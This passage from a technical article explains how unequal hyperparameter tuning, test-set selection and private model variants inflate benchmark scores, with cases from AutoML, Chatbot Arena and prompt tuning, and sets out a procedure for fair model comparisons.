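Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild because it was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation for 35 of the 40 models. That is less reassuring for studies that average over many runs, because averaging over 30 runs divides random variation by about 5.5 but does not reduce the inflation, which goes in the same direction every time.

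The experiment also gave every model the same 30 random trials, so it did not test unequal budgets. Bayesian optimisation or hand tuning might inflate scores more, because each choice builds on earlier results. The CIFAR-10 rankings are weak evidence because the models' scores were too far apart for the order to change easily. Still, the study is good evidence that tuning on the test data does little harm to a ranking when everyone does it to the same extent.

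### An AutoML result that did not last

The AutoML system in *Winning by Peeking*, whose time limit was checked only in its main loop, also selected models on the test data. The system, Orcetra, is a small program by Guilin Zhang and Kai Zhao that tries many standard models and keeps the best. On 513 public datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds, it beat two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 57.1% of the datasets. A sign test against FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

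Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while its rivals used the test data once. It also took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The tiny p-value shows only that Orcetra's lead was consistent across datasets. These advantages were consistent too, so they could explain the lead.

In August 2026 the developers reported a new run with the selection moved to validation data, a deadline enforced from outside the program, and an equal share of the computer for each system. These are the shares of wins on the 143 datasets they ran again:

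| System | Original protocol | Corrected protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Tie | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Orcetra's remaining lead over each rival was no longer statistically significant. To measure the effect of selection alone, the developers scored the same searches on 104 datasets, selecting once on the test data and once on validation data. Orcetra took 37.5% of the wins with test-data selection and 32.7% with validation selection. The developers attribute most of the rest of the 25-point fall to unequal computing time.

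That attribution is less certain than the 4.8-point measurement because several things changed in the new run. In an earlier 30-second comparison with FLAML alone, Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets although the two systems took about the same median time, so unequal time can't easily explain that result. The developers did not repeat that test under the corrected rules.

After 80 candidates, the luck from selecting on the test data added an average of only 0.27 accuracy points. This was about a fifth of what a formula that treats the candidates' errors as independent had predicted, because the candidates shared the same test rows and much of the noise cancelled out. Gains this small can still decide many wins, since Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification tasks was only 0.10 points in the original comparison.

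### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

With language models, the variants are often versions of a finished model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, see two anonymous answers to their question and vote on which is better. The site turns the votes into ratings on the same scale as TabArena's. Companies and journalists follow its leaderboard closely.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many model variants privately and publish only the score they wanted. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants and keeping the best raised a company's score by about 100 rating points.

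Luck in the votes probably accounts for only a small part of a 100-point gain. In an even match, one extra percentage point of wins is worth about 7 rating points. With 2,000 votes, the share of wins has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, or about 8 rating points. The best of ten equally good variants would then gain about 12 points by luck, and the best of 27 about 16. A 100-point gain would have to come mostly from real differences between variants, or from variants with far fewer votes. Real differences are a legitimate reason for a higher score, but a company that tried 27 variants had a much larger tuning budget than a university group that tried one.

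Companies could also tune on data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received less than a third. In their training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a set of Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%.

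Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that had submitted models to the Arena, and they say that experience prompted the study. They asked the site's operators to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once.

The operators rejected the findings. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they said that their rankings reflected millions of fresh human preferences, that testing variants before release was a legitimate way to find the one users like best, and that they published only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the main complaint. If a company releases whichever variant scored highest, the published score is still the result of selection.

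LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. This is true of the part of the bias that comes from luck. If the winner's first 2,000 votes overstate its rating by 16 points and it then collects 20,000 new votes, pooling all the votes reduces the error to about 1.5 points. But the site used to announce ratings after 2,000 votes, so the error was largest when a new model got the most attention. New votes also don't remove the advantage of having had more variants to choose from.

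Arena's operators said they would state openly that every company may test several variants. A later policy on the site's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* page also requires companies to confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can be retested.

### Choosing prompts

Prompts can be tuned like hyperparameters. A tuning program may write dozens of instructions for one language model, score them all and keep the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting inflation of the best score a winner's curse, after the tendency of auction winners to overpay.

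In simulations of equally good variants tested on 500 questions, the best of 3 variants scored 1.5 points above its true score on average, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points above. When one system had 50 variants and an equally good rival had 3, the system with 50 had the higher best score in 94% of simulations.

The correction, called SIREN, starts after the tuning program has produced a shortlist of prompts. It splits a separate set of questions in half, using one half to give each prompt a weight and the other to measure the weighted average accuracy. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. In the simulation, the remaining bias was at most 0.4 points.

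Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 comparisons. In each, they checked whether a method correctly reported that the tuned prompt was better or worse than the default. Reporting the shortlist's highest score gave the wrong answer in 67 comparisons (38%), if ties count as wrong. SIREN was wrong in 9 (5%).

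This difference exaggerates the effect of luck because the reference accuracy was calculated with SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. If two prompts have accuracies of 40% and 30%, SIREN gives them weights of about 52.5% and 47.5%, so the reference accuracy is about 35%. Reporting 40% for the better prompt then counts as a 5-point error, even though 40% is that prompt's true accuracy.

In a fairer check, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with how the prompt it chose performed on fresh data. Both methods got the direction right in 165 of the 176 comparisons, with an average error of 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Someone who intends to use the winning prompt would therefore have got the wrong answer in about 6% of cases. The 38% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a typical prompt from the shortlist beats the default.

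### When the luck cancels out

Tuning on the test data raised scores for every model that Fregonara's group tried, but the rankings stayed the same when all the models had the same number of trials. Rankings changed when one side had an advantage, as in the comparison of BERT with validation-tuned rivals, the original Orcetra results and the simulation with 50 variants against 3.

If every variant answered by coin flip, the best of one group's 50 variants would beat the best of another group's 5 by about 1.7 points on average on 1,000 questions. If both groups tried 50 variants, neither would have an advantage on average, though either could still lead by chance.

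Readers seldom know how many variants researchers tried before publishing a score, but the size of the test set is easier to find. A 2-point lead on ImageNet's 50,000 images is unlikely to be luck, even if it is the best result from a thousand variants. On a test set of a few hundred questions, picking the best of a handful of variants could produce the same lead by chance.

Inflated scores matter even when they rank models correctly. A hospital that needs at least 90% accuracy could choose the best model available and still find that it falls short on new patients.

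## How to run a fair comparison now

A researcher with a new model can avoid most of these problems by setting the rules of the comparison before the first run, since someone who has already seen some results can easily choose rules that favor the new model without meaning to.

### The procedure

1. Re-run every baseline in one code base and on the same data split. Otherwise a difference between libraries, which was large for TransE, can look like a difference between models. Check each re-run against its published score, because a large shortfall often means a bug or a bad setting.

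2. Offer each training trick to every model it fits. Otherwise the gap between two models includes the effect of the trick. Let the search switch the trick off as well, since a trick that helps one model can hurt another.

3. Fix the search spaces and the budget in advance. The guidelines in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* say that a search space should include the existing default values and be broad enough to contain the best ones. A researcher whose new model is trailing will be tempted to run a few more trials, and is much less likely to do so when it is ahead. If the best value falls at the edge of a range, the range was probably too narrow, so write down a rule for extending ranges and apply it to every model.

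4. Use only validation data to choose the configuration, the tricks and the moment to stop training. Tuning on the test data changes rankings mainly when one side does it more than the other, and readers usually can't tell whether that happened.

5. Train the chosen configuration again with several new seeds. Its score in the search was the best of many, so it probably includes some luck. Vary the starting values and the order of the data between runs, but keep the hardware and software the same. If five runs share one data order, any luck in that order affects all five, and averaging can't remove it.

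6. Report every trial and the total cost, including failed runs. Other researchers can then work out what a smaller search would have found, and decide whether they can afford to repeat the experiment.

### Two models and three tricks

Suppose a group wants to compare a new link-prediction model with an old one on FB15k-237. Three tricks work with both models: softmax cross-entropy, reciprocal relations and the cubic regulariser. Each can be on or off, which gives 8 combinations per model and 16 in all. The group runs 30 random trials for each of the 16, and each trial takes half an hour on one GPU.

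| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs to check the code and set the ranges | 20 | 10 |
| Search: 16 cells × 30 trials | 480 | 240 |
| Repeats: 16 cells × 5 seeds | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 580 | 290 |

If the group had tuned only the new model with all three tricks and copied the old model's score, the search would have taken 15 GPU-hours. The fair comparison takes about 19 times as many GPU-hours.

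For the main comparison, the group takes the cell with the best validation score for each model. Each model has then had 240 trials, not 30, and the paper should give both numbers. Suppose all three tricks together work best for both models, and the average test scores are:

| Model | No tricks | All three tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| New | 32.1 | 35.6 |

A paper that copied the old model's score would report a lead of 4.6 points, but the lead is only 0.4 when both models get equal training. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference with five seeds per model is 0.3 × √(2/5), or about 0.19, so this lead is only weak evidence that the new model is better.

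A group with less computing time could keep only the cells with no tricks and the cells with all three. That takes 80 GPU-hours, including the pilot, and still separates the effect of the model from the effect of the tricks. But the group would not learn which trick helped, or whether one of them made the old model worse.

### What should be equal?

In the example, both models get the same number of trials. Researchers can also equalise computing time, elapsed time or human effort, and the choice can affect which model wins.

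| Equal amount of | Tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Trials | methods whose trials are long and expensive, and methods with few hyperparameters |
| GPU-hours | methods that train quickly or have efficient code |
| Elapsed time | groups with many machines, and searches that can run in parallel |
| Human effort | methods the researcher already knows, and methods that work well at their defaults |

Equal computing time can allow very different numbers of trials. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave nine tuning methods 24 GPU-hours each, and the number of trials ranged from 289 to 629. Most of the difference came from configurations that ran out of memory and crashed within 30 seconds. Random search started 568 trials and completed about 250, while TPE started 317 and completed about 280.

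Elapsed time depends heavily on equipment. Random search can run all its trials at once on enough machines, whereas Bayesian optimisation needs some results before it can choose the next configuration. *Best Practices*, from the COSEAL research network, therefore suggests also comparing a new tuning method with random search given 2, 4 or 10 times the resources.

Human effort is the hardest part of tuning to measure, because trial counts do not include experience with a model. Fixing the search spaces in advance at least lets readers see some of the effect of that experience.

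Counting the tuning budget in trials suits a comparison of methods that need about the same compute to train, and counting it in GPU-hours suits advice to people with limited computing power. Recording both takes little effort, and if the same method wins by either count, the choice of unit doesn't matter.

### A comparison registered in advance

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) follows much of this procedure to compare two ways of improving a language model with automatically checked answers. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model answers each question many times and then trains on its own correct answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also uses the wrong answers. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The comparison used a four-billion-parameter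 model and a set of computer-generated number puzzles.

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, the results that would refute them and the criterion for success before the first training run in September 2026. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a harder test set. Chaudhry tuned the baseline, RFT, with 27 runs, nine for each of three sets of training questions. GRPO used one published recipe with no search, so if it won, the reason could not be that it had more tuning in this study.

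GRPO beat RFT in the main comparison, 77.8% to 66.9%. Chaudhry expected RFT to close most of that gap if it trained only on questions that the original model sometimes got right, but this lowered RFT's score by 2.7 points.

The paper also lists where the experiment departed from the plan. The registered plan called for equal sampling, but in the main comparison GRPO trained on 19,200 sampled answers and RFT had 14,016 to draw on. After seeing the test results, Chaudhry added two comparisons with equal sampling and labelled them as later additions. GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points in these. Other budgets were still unequal, and in one of the added comparisons RFT trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million.

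The whole project used 252.7 GPU-hours. The 24 losing configurations in the RFT search used 70.7 of those, so tuning the baseline accounted for a little over a quarter of the total.

The RFT baseline may still have been weak. Chaudhry chose its settings on 100 validation questions, where an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points. On one question set, the nine configurations scored between 58% and 66%, which is too close to rank them reliably, although some of the noise cancels because they all answered the same questions. The search covered only the learning rate and the length of training. Chaudhry thinks limiting the number of easy examples might have narrowed the gap, but the search did not test this. In the main comparison, RFT did no better than the untrained model, which scored 67.3%. GRPO's recipe came from earlier work on the same kind of puzzle, so it may have had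 tuning that this study did not count. Chaudhry limits the claim to this version of RFT at this budget.

### What guidelines and conferences require

COSEAL's December 2025 guidelines come closest to the procedure above. They recommend giving every method the same search budget, explaining any differences in set-up, and trying to get the best possible performance from every method, including the baselines. They warn against "asymmetric evaluation", in which a group uses 80% of its computing budget on its own method and leaves little for the baselines. But COSEAL invites researchers to depart from these recommendations when they have a good reason.

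Conferences can enforce their rules, but they demand less. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without its checklist before review. Authors must state whether they have:

- specified the data splits and hyperparameters, and how they chose them
- provided code that reproduces the main results, with scripts for the baselines as well as the new method
- reported error bars or other information about statistical significance
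- given the computing resources for each experiment, including whether the project used more than the reported experiments did

No item on the list covers how many trials each method had or whether the numbers were equal. Authors may also answer "no" and explain that, for example, error bars would take too much computation. A paper could therefore meet every requirement after running 500 trials for its own model and 5 for each baseline.

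The *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covered the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the bounds of each hyperparameter. If a paper reports both for every method, readers can at least see whether the methods were tuned unequally.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) goes further and proposes guidelines that limit the tuning budget, so that results depend less on a group's computing power and more on its method. It does not suggest a number or a unit for the limit. Such a limit would be hard to check in an ordinary paper, because nobody can see trials that the researchers leave out. It is easier to enforce in a contest like AlgoPerf, where the organisers run the trials themselves.

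Researchers also need a reason to publish re-runs in which an old model catches up. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lists "Negative Results" as a contribution type, though it says the bar is high.

### When nobody can retrain the baseline

The main objection to this approach is the compute it requires. The example above needs only 290 GPU-hours, but a training run on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000. Thirty trials of that size would use 21.6 million GPU-hours, and most groups don't have the compute for even one.

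Researchers can run the comparison on smaller models, as long as they limit their claims to that scale. The advantage of new optimizers over AdamW, for instance, shrank as models grew. They can also restrict the comparison to the stages they can repeat. Chaudhry started both methods from the same public language model instead of training one from scratch.

Publishing trial results lets many groups share the computation. COSEAL's guidelines describe tabular benchmarks, whose creators train every configuration in a small search space once and publish the scores, so other researchers can look up a result without training anything. Surrogate benchmarks use a statistical model to predict the scores of untried configurations. They run in a fraction of a second, but the predictions can rank methods differently from real training, so the guidelines suggest checking key results with real runs. Dehghani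 and colleagues suggested that conferences lend computing power and expertise to authors who need them for a thorough evaluation.

If none of this is possible, a paper can still report that one finished model scores higher than another on the same test, which may be enough for someone choosing between them. But it can't attribute the difference to a new architecture or optimizer, because the models may also differ in data, size and tuning.

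### Can AI agents do the tuning?

AI agents already do some of the work people used to do. Chaudhry used an AI coding assistant to build much of the training and evaluation software, then checked the reported numbers against the logs. For a group that avoids re-running baselines because the old code is awkward to use, such an assistant may help more than a better search method.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether language models are also good at choosing the settings. They used *autoresearch*, a public project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code to improve a language model of about 50 million parameters. Each trial lasted five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and three seeds. The score is validation bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991.

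| Tuning method | Best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent choosing 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| Hybrid (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| Hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

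The hybrid combines CMA-ES, an older search algorithm, with a language model that can replace the algorithm's suggestion in about 30% of trials. It had the best average, but with the smaller language model its lead over TPE was only 0.0005, much less than TPE's variation between seeds. With Claude Opus 4.6 the lead was 0.0029, which is more convincing but still based on only three seeds.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to older methods. A stronger language model did not always help. The code-editing agent did no better with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Qwen3.5-27B, though with Claude Opus 4.6 it practically tied with TPE. The study dates from March 2026 and covers one small task, so it is weak evidence of how newer models would do.

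The tie is good news for anyone re-tuning a baseline, because TPE is free and needs no language model. TPE does need a search space, though. Ferreira and colleagues extracted the 14 hyperparameters from the code automatically but set their ranges by hand, which an agent might be able to do instead. Letting an agent edit the code freely is riskier, because it can change the architecture or the optimizer, and the result may no longer be the baseline.

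Agents do not reduce the computing time each trial takes. Ferreira and colleagues left the language models' own computing time out of the 24-hour budget, so the agents used more than the budget suggests. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on a single speedrun track. If agents make it easy to run hundreds of trials, authors may use them mostly on their own models, which would make comparisons less equal.

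### Reading a table of copied scores

Many published tables will still contain copied scores. A caption or footnote may identify them, and a score that matches one in an older paper to the last digit is almost certainly a copy. Gaps in a baseline's row also suggest copying, because anyone who ran the baseline could usually have filled them in.

For each copied score, it helps to check its year, whether the test was the same (including the data split, data preparation and scoring code), and whether a later paper reports a better score for the same method. It also helps to know whether the baseline had the new model's loss function, regulariser and sampling method, and how many tuning trials each model had. If the paper gives no trial count for the baselines, it is safest to assume they had fewer.

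Past re-runs on the same benchmark roughly indicate how large a gap must be to suggest that a new model is better. On FB15k-237, re-tuning raised the MRR of DistMult and ComplEx by about 10 points from their first reported scores, so a 5-point lead over one of those early scores is very weak evidence. The same lead over a re-tuned score would be much stronger evidence, because another search would probably improve the baseline by less.

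Some gaps are informative even when a paper copies its baseline scores from earlier work. If a copied baseline beats the new model on the same test, that is evidence against the new model, because more tuning could only have helped the baseline, unless its score was inflated by test-set tuning or leaked data. A new model's lead is good evidence of improvement if the baseline had more tuning, or if specialists in the older method produced the baseline's score on exactly the same test.

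A gap is also more believable if there is a reason tuning could not close it. For example, DistMult can't represent one-way relations under any configuration, and it trailed ComplEx on WN18 even after careful re-tuning.

Finally, readers can look for comparisons run for the paper itself. A paper may copy all its baseline scores and still include an ablation of its own model. If the versions with and without the new component had the same hyperparameter search, the difference between them is better evidence for the component than the paper's lead over the copied scores.
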